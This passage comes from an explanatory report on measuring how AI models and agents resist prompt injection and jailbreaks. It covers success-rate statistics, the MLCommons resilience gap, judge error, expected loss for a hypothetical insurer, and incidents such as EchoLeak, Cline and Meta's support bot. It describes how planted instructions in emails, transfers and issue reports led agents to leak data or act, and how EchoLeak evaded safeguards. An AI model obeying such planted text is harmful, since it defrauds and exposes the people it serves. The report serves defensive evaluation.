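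The attackers in that test had up to ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios, or up to 1,290 in all. The formula should use the number of scenarios, not the number of attempts, which would give a bound ten times lower, 0.23%. Attempts at the same scenario involve the same web page and task, so a model that resists the first will probably resist the others. If a scenario either always fails or never does, ten attempts provide no more information than one.

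The mistake also makes margins too narrow when some attacks succeed. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 20 scenarios and get 20 successes, all in the same scenario. Treating the 2,000 attempts as independent gives a success rate of 1% with a margin of about 0.4 points. Calculating a rate for each scenario and treating the 20 rates as the sample gives a margin of about 2 points. That interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a success rate, so 20 scenarios are too few for this method.

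A large number of attempts can come from a small sample of environments. Each success rate in one of Anthropic's earlier browser tests came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, with up to 100 allowed per environment. If the attacker used all 100 each time, the test covered only about 22 to 32 environments. More attempts would have made the estimates for those environments more precise, but the test would have needed more environments to measure how the models do elsewhere.

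Repeated attempts are still useful for finding which attacks are reliable. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times and calculating a separate success rate for each one. Two collections of 100 attacks might both have a 20% success rate when each attack is tried once. In one collection, 20 attacks might work every time, while in the other, every attack works one time in five. An attacker with the first collection could keep only the 20 reliable attacks.

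None of these intervals covers attacks that the testers didn't sample. If all 500 of the insurer's attacked claims used hidden text, the 3.5-point margin doesn't apply to forged photographs. A new technique could succeed every time without contradicting the interval, and testing another 10,000 claims with hidden text wouldn't change that. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related point about comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample makes both figures more precise, but the comparison remains invalid.

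### The MLCommons resilience gap

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, has applied a paired comparison to jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 as a draft in October 2025. It reports a *resilience gap*:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

The clean run in this benchmark uses undisguised harmful requests rather than ordinary tasks, so both figures measure how well a model avoids harmful answers, not how much useful work it does.

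For text models, Goel and colleagues took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark. The requests cover 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. An attack generator rewrote each request using every tactic in its collection, including placing the request in a fictional scene and encoding or translating it. MLCommons has not published the exact attacks. The same judge, a single language model with written instructions, labeled the responses in both the clean and attacked runs as safe or unsafe.

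For models that also accept images, the researchers used 400 prompts that combine a picture with a short text. The two parts are dangerous only in combination, as when a picture of bleach appears with the question "Should I drink this?" This version covered five hazards and only two attack tactics.

| Input | Models | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
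| Text | 39 | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |
| Image and text | 5 | 83.3% | 58.0% | 25.3 points |

According to MLCommons, all 39 text models scored worse under attack than without it. Of the five image-and-text models, one scored better under attack. The average gap was larger for the image-and-text models, but this doesn't show that images make models easier to attack, because the prompts, tactics and models all differed between the two groups.

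Among text models, the gap was largest for hate (25.7 points) and smallest for sexual content (6.4). The ranking was different for images, where suicide and self-harm had the largest gap (29.9 points) despite having the second smallest for text (15.3).

The draft was a trial of the method. All the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and the results were anonymous. The researchers chose models mainly because they were easy to run, and skipped any that didn't work. The average of 19.8 points therefore describes those 39 models and doesn't estimate the gap for AI models in general.

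### Version 1.0

The full version followed in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight named open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They used 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly. The test covers only text and single messages, so it excludes agents, tools and attackers who adapt over a conversation.

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The draft's gap was much larger, at 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn that the difference isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

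The average also combines two very different groups. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the draft's result, so the average for the five larger models must have been about zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, so the draft's finding that every text model did worse no longer holds.

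With only eight models, the difference between the groups is tentative. One of the three smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating one of the attacks and selecting the settings for others, which may have increased its gap.

A negative gap can mean that a model detected the attack and refused, that it failed to interpret the disguised request, or that the judge missed a harmful answer in an unusual format. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which had happened. A model might also refuse every request that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless ones. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would reveal this, and the researchers may run that test in future.

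### How judging errors change the gap

The judge in version 1.0 is a group of models that work in stages. They check for a refusal, decode the response if necessary, and rate both how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the highest rating on either scale.

The researchers checked the judge against 859 human-labeled responses. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The judge in the draft had missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%. The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people agreed well on an initial 40 responses, but a single person labeled the rest.

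Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let *t* be the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags:

measured unsafe rate = *t* × true unsafe rate + *f* × (1 − true unsafe rate)

If *t* and *f* are the same in both runs, subtracting one run from the other gives:

measured gap = (*t* − *f*) × true gap

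A judge's errors don't cancel out when its error rates are the same on clean and attacked runs. If it catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones in both, a true gap of 20 percentage points would be measured as 16.

The published error rates can't be used to correct the measured gap. With the rates from version 1.0, *t* − *f* is 0.836 − 0.379 = 0.457, which would make the true gap more than twice the measured one, but these rates are inconsistent with the benchmark's own results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would label at least 37.9% of all responses unsafe, even if every one were safe. The benchmark reports only 11.08% and 18.65%. The draft has the same problem in its clean run, where the judge labeled 20.1% of responses unsafe. The responses used to measure the error rates were probably harder to judge than typical ones, perhaps because they included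 fewer plain refusals.

The judge's errors may also differ between the runs, because responses to disguised requests often have unusual formats. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail 50% of the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each could still produce measured failure rates of 46% and 60% if it tends to miss unsafe responses from one system and flag safe responses from the other. The same difference in errors between a clean and an attacked run would create a 14-point gap even if the true failure rates were equal.

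### Averages and worst cases

The resilience gap gives every attack equal weight, but a real attacker would choose the ones that work. If five tactics each succeed 40% of the time, the average is 40%. Adding five that never work lowers the average to 20%, although the attacker can do as much damage as before.

The draft's results show that an average can obscure large differences between tactics and between models. All but one of the text tactics lowered at least one model's share of safe responses by more than 30 points. One image tactic always worked against one model and never against another. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, almost twice the average for all attacks. Encoding tricks and several other types did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

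Averages over domains can mislead in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost under $300, but only $24 in its weakest domain.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once and don't present their grades as an assessment of risk. The share of requests on which at least one attack works is a measure closer to the worst case. The researchers recorded the result of every tactic on every request, which is enough to calculate this share, but the draft reports only averages.

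The highest success rate among many attacks tends to be an overestimate because it partly reflects luck. If 20 techniques each truly succeed 10% of the time and the insurer tries each on 50 claims, the highest measured rate will typically be about 18%. Testing that technique again on fresh claims would give a fairer estimate. The average across techniques is less sensitive to luck, so it is better for tracking whether the assistant improves from month to month, while the worst case is closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

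### Absolute and relative gaps

The same results can make an attack look mild or severe, depending on whether they are reported as success rates or failure rates. The insurer's success rate fell from 90% to 73%, a drop of 17 points, or 19% in relative terms. Its failure rate rose from 10% to 27%, so failures became 2.7 times as common.

The choice between absolute and relative figures matters most when failures are rare without an attack, as some of the hazards in version 1.0 show:

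| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 4.9 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 |

Violent crimes had the largest gap by either measure, but intellectual property had the highest unsafe rate under attack. Maple and colleagues explain that models consistently refuse plain requests about violent crime, so an attack has more refusals to overcome. Where models often fail without an attack, the unsafe rate has less room to rise, and a model that always gave unsafe answers would have a resilience gap of zero.

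Ratios are unreliable when the clean rate is very low. For each hazard, eight models each answered 24 clean requests, giving 192 responses, so the 1.56% clean rate for violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers. Three more would have cut the ratio from 10.7 to 5.3 but the gap by only 1.6 points. The negative gap for sexual content may also be due to chance. Even if the 192 responses were independent, the clean rate for sexual content alone would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points.

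Companies can compare attack success rates by ratio or by percentage points, and can choose whichever flatters their product. The Opus 5 system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 10 times as likely as Opus 5 to fall to an attack within 15 attempts. The rates are 20.0% and 2.0%, a difference of 18 percentage points. Rates of 1% and 0.1% would also differ tenfold, but by less than one percentage point.

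Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, since they can miss a large relative increase from a low base. Cisco (2026) suggests a manual review for any model whose results differ by more than 15 points between test regimes. Applied to clean and attacked runs, that rule would flag a model whose failure rate rose from 40% to 56%, but not one whose rate rose from 0.1% to 14%, even though attacks made its failures 140 times as common.

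## From test results to deployment risk

The insurer's testers found that 20% of attacked claims ended in a false payment. To estimate the risk from that figure, the managers also need to know how many attacks to expect and what each kind of failure costs.

### Expected loss

*Expected loss* is the average cost of failures over many similar periods. For a pipeline that receives both ordinary and attacked items, it has two parts:

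expected loss = (ordinary items × error rate × cost per error) + (attacked items × attack success rate × cost per success)

Suppose the assistant processes a million items a month and gets 1% of the ordinary ones wrong, and each error costs $1 to correct by letter. Ordinary errors then cost about $10,000 a month. Suppose also that 100 of the items contain an attack, and that 20% of these lead to a false payment of $50,000. The attacks then cost 100 × 20% × $50,000 = $1,000,000 a month, so one item in 10,000 accounts for 99% of the expected loss.

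A clean benchmark leaves out attacked items by definition, and sampling real traffic hardly helps. A random sample of 10,000 items would contain one attacked item on average, and more than a third of such samples would have none. Only about 18% of all samples would include a successful attack, which would look like one more error among roughly a hundred.

The result depends heavily on the size of the false payment and the number of attacks:

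| Attacked items a month | False payment | Cost of ordinary errors | Cost of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

If a false payment costs only $100, ordinary errors dominate at 100 attacks a month, and the insurer would do better to spend its money on accuracy. When nearly all items are ordinary, attacks cost more than ordinary errors if:

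share of items attacked × attack success rate × cost per success > clean error rate × cost per ordinary error

In the $50,000 case, the left side is $1 per item and the right side is one cent. This can happen even when the attack success rate is no higher than the clean error rate. At an attack success rate of 0.5%, half the clean error rate, attacks would still cost $25,000 a month.

A clean score therefore understates risk when outsiders can gain something by writing to the pipeline's inputs, some of their attempts work, and nothing downstream stops or reverses the damage. It is a much better guide to risk for an assistant that sorts the insurer's internal mail into folders, because outsiders have little to gain and a clerk can undo any mistake.

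Expected loss also doesn't show how bad a single month can be. If the 100 attacks succeed or fail independently, the insurer will usually make between 12 and 28 false payments. But if all 100 use the same technique, which has a 20% chance of working that month, the insurer will on average lose nothing in four months out of five and $5 million in the other. The expected loss is $1 million a month in both cases.

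### Why the number of attacks changes

The least certain figure in the calculation is the 100 attacked items, because attempted fraud, unlike hail, can become more frequent when an insurer handles fraudulent claims badly.

An attempt with a 20% chance of a $50,000 payment is worth $10,000 on average to the attacker. If it costs $2,000 in forged documents, time and legal risk, it is worth making. If the insurer cuts the success rate to 2%, the average gain falls to $1,000, which is less than the attempt costs. A better defense can therefore reduce both the success rate and the number of attacks. Both rise when someone shares a technique that works, because others can copy it without having to find it themselves.

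*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls for threat models based on costs. In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that a real attacker picks the cheapest strategy that reaches the goal. Google expects planted instructions to become more common for similar reasons. These instructions used to be difficult to write, and hijacked systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably, but AI systems are now more capable and attackers have begun to automate their work.

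A count of past attacks is therefore a weak forecast, especially for a new assistant, which has no attack history. The insurer can instead estimate losses for several possible numbers of attacks a month. With false payments of $50,000, attacks cost more than ordinary errors whether there are 10, 100 or 1,000 a month, so the managers don't need a precise forecast. With false payments of $100, attacks cost more only if there are more than 500 a month.

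### Planted instructions on the public web

Google's scan of the Common Crawl web archive is one of the few attempts to count planted instructions. The researchers first searched for typical phrases, then used a Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. They needed the later steps because most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

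Although malicious cases rose by 32% in three months, the researchers saw little use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The scan could have missed attacks with unusual wording, and it didn't cover most social media or pages behind a login. It also couldn't show whether any AI system had read or obeyed the malicious instructions, so the 32% measures the increase in attempts, not damage.

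Forcepoint, which published its own search in the same week, also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint's researchers found the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organized tooling. Later reports add to this evidence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

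### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files, leak confidential data to an outsider. The victim didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removes links from answers, and browser rules about which sites a page may contact. Each safeguard stopped the obvious version of what it was designed to block, so a static test built from obvious versions could have given all three good scores.

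Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on June 11. In the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, though Copilot's default settings had very likely left most organizations exposed.

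Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponized a prompt injection to steal data from a live AI product. That wording can suggest a criminal attack, but the only people known to have used EchoLeak were the researchers who found it. It is strong evidence that a widely used pipeline was vulnerable, but not that criminals were exploiting it. The severity rating helps estimate how much harm a successful attack would do, but not how often one will happen. Still, victims would have seen no sign of the attack, so the finding of no exploitation depends on what Microsoft could detect in its own records.

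A case from April 2026 is closer to the insurer's. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of the AI assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a €0.02 transfer with planted instructions in its description. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then present a phishing message as part of its answer. Sending such transfers to 1,000 customers would take €20 and the work of writing the text. Vissers and Van hamme work for a company that sells protection for AI agents.

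Researchers frequently demonstrate attacks on AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. These demonstrations show that attacks are possible and sometimes need few resources, but a month with four demonstrations isn't necessarily more dangerous for users than a month with none.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

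In February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorized version of Cline, a coding agent. The company behind Cline had set up a Claude-based agent to sort incoming problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that instructions planted in a report could therefore expose the credentials the company used to publish its software.

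Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But while replacing the exposed credentials, staff deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the still-active credential to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline replaced that version after about eight hours.

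LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines could be lower than the headline claims, because one machine can download a program several times. Rizwan found no malicious code and no theft of user data. The harm was small because the intruder chose to install a legitimate program, but the same credential would have allowed something much worse. The link to prompt injection is also less certain than the headline suggests. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records only that the intruder "reportedly" used it, and Rizwan explains how the flaw exposed the credential but does not trace how the intruder obtained it.

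The harm was much greater at Meta, which announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Attackers asked it to change the email address on other people's Instagram accounts and then took the accounts over. Meta revealed that over 20,000 accounts were hacked and stolen (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the targets included the Obama White House account and two short usernames that reportedly had a combined market value of over $1 million.

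The attackers also reused a method that worked. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages indicating that the method had been around for several months. Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on May 29, the day a wave of prominent takeovers began.

Reports differ on whether the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, which affects how many people were at risk. The Decoder writes that they did, while Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the flaw affected accounts without it. Whittaker had seen Meta's breach notice, so this later account is probably more reliable.

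The attackers made an ordinary request to change the address on an account that wasn't theirs, and the system didn't properly check who was asking. The Decoder calls this a prompt injection, although the attackers hid nothing in material that the assistant read. A clean benchmark of requests from genuine owners would have counted the same change of address as a success.

| Case | Who is known to have used the flaw | Known harm |
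|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | None |
| Bunq, April 2026 | Researchers | None reported |
| Cline, February 2026 | Unknown outsider | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads |
| Meta, to May 2026 | Criminals | Over 20,000 hijacked accounts |

### Do stress tests overstate the risk?

Some researchers think that adversarial testing assumes attackers whom few real systems will face. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied a phishing detector and found that the people who evaded it had used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to fool such a detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove that real attackers never compute gradients.

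*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others presented as real-world cases. Some came from academics without malicious intent, and others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ares* that only insiders would have the complete knowledge that many tests give the attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or freely query it, so crude changes made without feedback are the more practical threat.

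Deployed models also have other protections. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, and the system delays its responses, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to those systems. They found that attackers seldom succeed on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of the software and models, and recommended cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs.

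For these reasons, the insurer should lower its estimate. The 20% success rate came from capable testers, and most real attackers may be less skilled. If 90 of the 100 attacks are crude and succeed 2% of the time, while the other ten match the testers' 20% rate, the insurer should expect 3.8 false payments instead of 20. The attacks would then cost $190,000 a month, less than a fifth of the original estimate but still 19 times the cost of ordinary errors. If the crude attackers obtain the better technique, the cost returns to $1 million a month.

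Simple attacks can also be effective. Evtimov and colleagues found unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against, and the Instagram hijackers succeeded just by asking. Gradients matter less for language models because people can attack them with handwritten text. The rarity of gradient attacks is therefore a reason to include simple, handwritten attacks in a stress test, and it doesn't justify relying on the clean score. Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from spam, phishing and image systems that couldn't send money or run commands.

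An attacker's access depends on the product. A claimant can't inspect the insurer's guard model or make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. But Khan confirmed the Cline flaw on a copy of the company's repository, without testing the original. An attacker could do the same with any pipeline that is public or for sale.

The best argument against relying on attack success rates is that permissions and human approval can limit the damage even when the models fail. Suppose that each month the insurer makes 5,000 payments of more than $10,000 each, and a person reviews every one at a cost of $10, or $50,000 in total. If the reviewers stop 90% of the false payments, the loss from attacks falls from $1,000,000 to $100,000. The net saving is $850,000, which few improvements to a model could match. The Decoder suggests that the right safeguard at Meta would have been a mandatory confirmation sent to the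 original email address.

These controls can fail too, so the stress test should include them. Cline's agent had only read access to the company's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions, which gave an attacker a way around the restriction. In EchoLeak, the user had no step to approve or refuse. A claims handler who sees only the assistant's summary may approve a false payment for the same reason the orchestrator did. The insurer will overstate the risk if it tests the assistant without its reviewers, and understate it if it assumes that they catch everything.

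### What operational records can show

Once the assistant is in use, its records provide evidence that no test can, including what real attackers try and how much damage successful attacks do. These records are less useful for estimating how well the assistant resists attack.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to explain why crash reports alone don't measure risk. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but early reports may be incomplete, several can describe the same crash, and the data don't include the miles driven. A company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. A study of Waymo's cars could compare crashes with 7.14 million miles of driving because the company had the mileage, but companies that hold the best data also have an interest in the result.

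The equivalent of miles driven for attacks is the number of attempts, which few organizations know. Google counted attempts on web pages but couldn't see their results, and incident databases record results but not how many attempts were made, so neither source gives an attack success rate. A stress test does give one, but it doesn't show how often real attackers will try.

Some successful attacks also enter the records late or not at all. After the Instagram takeovers, TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw* quoted Meta as saying that there had been "no breach of our systems" and that accounts remained secure. About a week later, the count of accounts taken over was more than 20,000.

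Suppose the insurer finds no false payments in its first six months. If it would have noticed any that occurred and attacks arrive at a steady rate, the upper 95% bound is about 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 false payments a month, or $25,000 a month. If it notices only one in four, the bound rises to two a month, or $100,000. Neither figure covers losses after someone discovers a technique that works and shares it.

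The insurer can estimate how many attacks it misses by planting harmless test attacks in live traffic and counting how many its staff notice. It can also focus its audits on the largest payments. A random sample of 10,000 items would contain 0.2 false payments on average. If all 20 of the month's false payments are among the 5,000 largest, auditing 1,000 of those at random would find about four, provided the auditors check the facts with the garage instead of rereading the claimant's file.

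## What an evaluation report should state

The managers, auditors and customers who rely on a stress test usually didn't see it run. If the insurer's testers report only that attacks succeed 20% of the time, these readers can't judge whether that is alarming, because a different test of the same assistant could have given 2% or 60%. They also need to know which system the testers attacked, what the attacker could do, and how the testers counted successes.

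### Which system answered

A product name doesn't always identify the model behind a result. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 include *fallbacks*, which are an older model's answers to requests that a classifier blocked. In one coding test, 9.26% of attack attempts succeeded, all of them against the older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests. A buyer who saw only the 9.26% would have attributed those successes to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests aren't a fair test of it because they were only the ones the classifier didn't block.

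The mix of models can change with each release. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, so the older models now answer a smaller share and the 9.26% figure no longer describes the product. A report should name every model that can answer and the share of requests each one handled.

A report should also state the settings used in each test. Anthropic's September card corrects an error by Gray Swan, whose tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had left thinking on. With the correct settings, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it. Anyone who had turned thinking off based on the earlier figures would have accepted a much higher risk than they realized.

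Sometimes the tested version isn't the one that customers get. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the outside evaluator METR tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the released one. A newer version can also be easier to attack. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it found the two models' resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

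The report must also state which safeguards were on during testing. Results for a configuration that nobody can buy, such as Anthropic's browser products without safeguards, help engineers see how much each safeguard contributes. Customers need results for the configuration they will use.

### What the attacker could do

The threat model, the entry points and the types of attack determine what a success rate covers. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through documents. Strangers reach the insurer's assistant through documents, and a report that gave only the first figure would understate the success rate of such attacks by a factor of about 75.

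A stronger attacker can reverse a ranking. Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, with thinking | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 5 against the older version of Shade and better against the newer one. A report should therefore state which version it used, since "We tested it with Shade" isn't enough to compare the models. If it calls the test adaptive, it should also state that Shade had again practiced only on earlier models, though on the same scenarios.

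An evaluation report should state which version of a benchmark it used and whether the tests included fallbacks, because a benchmark's contents can change while its name stays the same. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gave 4.8% for the same number of attempts, but by then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests included fallbacks. Without those details, a reader might conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

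### How the testers counted

The same improvement can look large when measured per attempt and small when measured per scenario. Against the newer Shade attacker, Anthropic's probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40, so an attacker with 200 attempts could still succeed in almost every scenario.

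Reporting the rate of successful defenses instead of successful attacks can make a large improvement look small. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the defense rate against indirect attacks rises from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, a gain of less than four percentage points. But the attack success rate falls about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

An evaluation report should give confidence intervals when few attacks succeed. In computer-use tests, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic writes that this difference is indistinguishable from noise, but readers could easily miss that if a table showed only the rates, 0.07% and 0.18%.

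An evaluation report should give the result for the worst category alongside the average. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts was 1.0% overall but 4.1% in computer use. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions. Without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, the model caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases overall, but the rate for unauthorized transactions was 6.8%. An insurer about to let a model send money should look at the rate for unauthorized transactions.

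The report should also give clean results on the same tasks, so that readers can tell whether a pipeline is safe only because it refuses everything. It should include the grader's error rate so that they can estimate how many of the successes were real.

### A sample report for the insurer

The insurer's testers could fit all this on one page. The figures are hypothetical and include the 500 paired claims from the earlier comparison.

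| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims assistant, release 14, tested November 2–13, 2026. Reader 3.1, orchestrator 5.0 and guard 2.2, default settings, no fallback models. The payment tool logged transfers without making them |
| Attacker | A claimant who wants money the insurer doesn't owe, can edit only their own documents, knows how the guard works and sees only the decision letter |
| Entry points | Invoices and claim forms |
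| Static test | Planted instructions in invisible text (250 claims) or visible text (250 claims), one attempt per claim |
| Adaptive test | 100 other claims, up to 10 attempts each, revised after every decision. Four testers, five days, $12,000 |
| Success | The tool logs a payment the insurer doesn't owe. The unit is one claim |
| Grader | The payment log for false payments. For everything else, two claims handlers who didn't know which run they were judging. They disagreed on 3% of cases |
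| Claims without an attack | 450 of 500 right (90%) |
| Same claims under attack | 365 of 500 right (73%). Gap: 17 points (95% interval 13.5 to 20.5). Twelve claims never finished |
| False payments, static test | 100 of 500 claims (20%, interval 16.5 to 23.5). Three of these also occurred without an attack |
| Worst category | Visible text: 70 of 250 (28%, interval 22 to 34). Invisible text: 30 of 250 (12%) |
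| False payments, adaptive test | 41 of 100 claims (41%, interval 31 to 51) |
| Guard switched off, static test | 160 of 500 claims falsely paid (32%) |
| False alarms | The guard blocked 10 of 500 honest claims |
| Not tested | Photographs, emails, notes on old claims, garage websites, data leaks, attackers with a copy of the system, human reviewers |
| Withheld | The attack texts, which the insurer's auditor may inspect |

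A salesperson could cite this page to say that the assistant resists 80% of attacks, and a critic could cite it to say that the assistant makes false payments on 41% of claims if the attacker keeps trying. Both statements are true, but a manager reading the page can see that they describe different tests and that the second is closer to what a persistent claimant might achieve. The manager can also see that the guard prevented only about 60 of the 160 false payments made without it.

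### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards within two days of each other in September 2026. The table compares what the cards state about prompt injection and, where OpenAI's methods differ, about jailbreaks.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Coding, tool use, computer use, browser | Coding, tool use and computer use in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's own tests cover users' messages and third-party content |
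| Attempts | 1, 10 and 15 in Gray Swan's test, 200 with Shade, 10 in the browser | 1, 10 and 15 in Gray Swan's test. An average rate in its own injection tests. Several budgets for jailbreaks |
| Safeguards | Probes off and on for coding and computer use. In the browser, all injection safeguards off or auto mode on. Blocking classifiers active | On in Gray Swan's test. Off for jailbreaks. Not specified for its own injection tests |
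| Unit | Share of attempts and number of scenarios | Mostly the share of successful defenses |

Anthropic's card makes it easier to see what each safeguard contributes. OpenAI's card includes a type of test that Anthropic's prompt-injection results lack. The attacker adjusts a jailbreak over several messages, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI also gives 95% intervals for its static jailbreak tests, and it generated half of those attacks with a model that had supplied no training data. Neither company's prompt-injection section gives the share of users' tasks completed under attack, so readers can't tell how often a model resisted an attack by abandoning the user's work.

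OpenAI discloses more than it did in the spring. VentureBeat reported that the April card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in only one place and only for known attacks. OpenAI has since dropped two older tests because recent models do too well on them. The Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, both have change logs. The Astra log lists a correction to health results that a configuration error had distorted.

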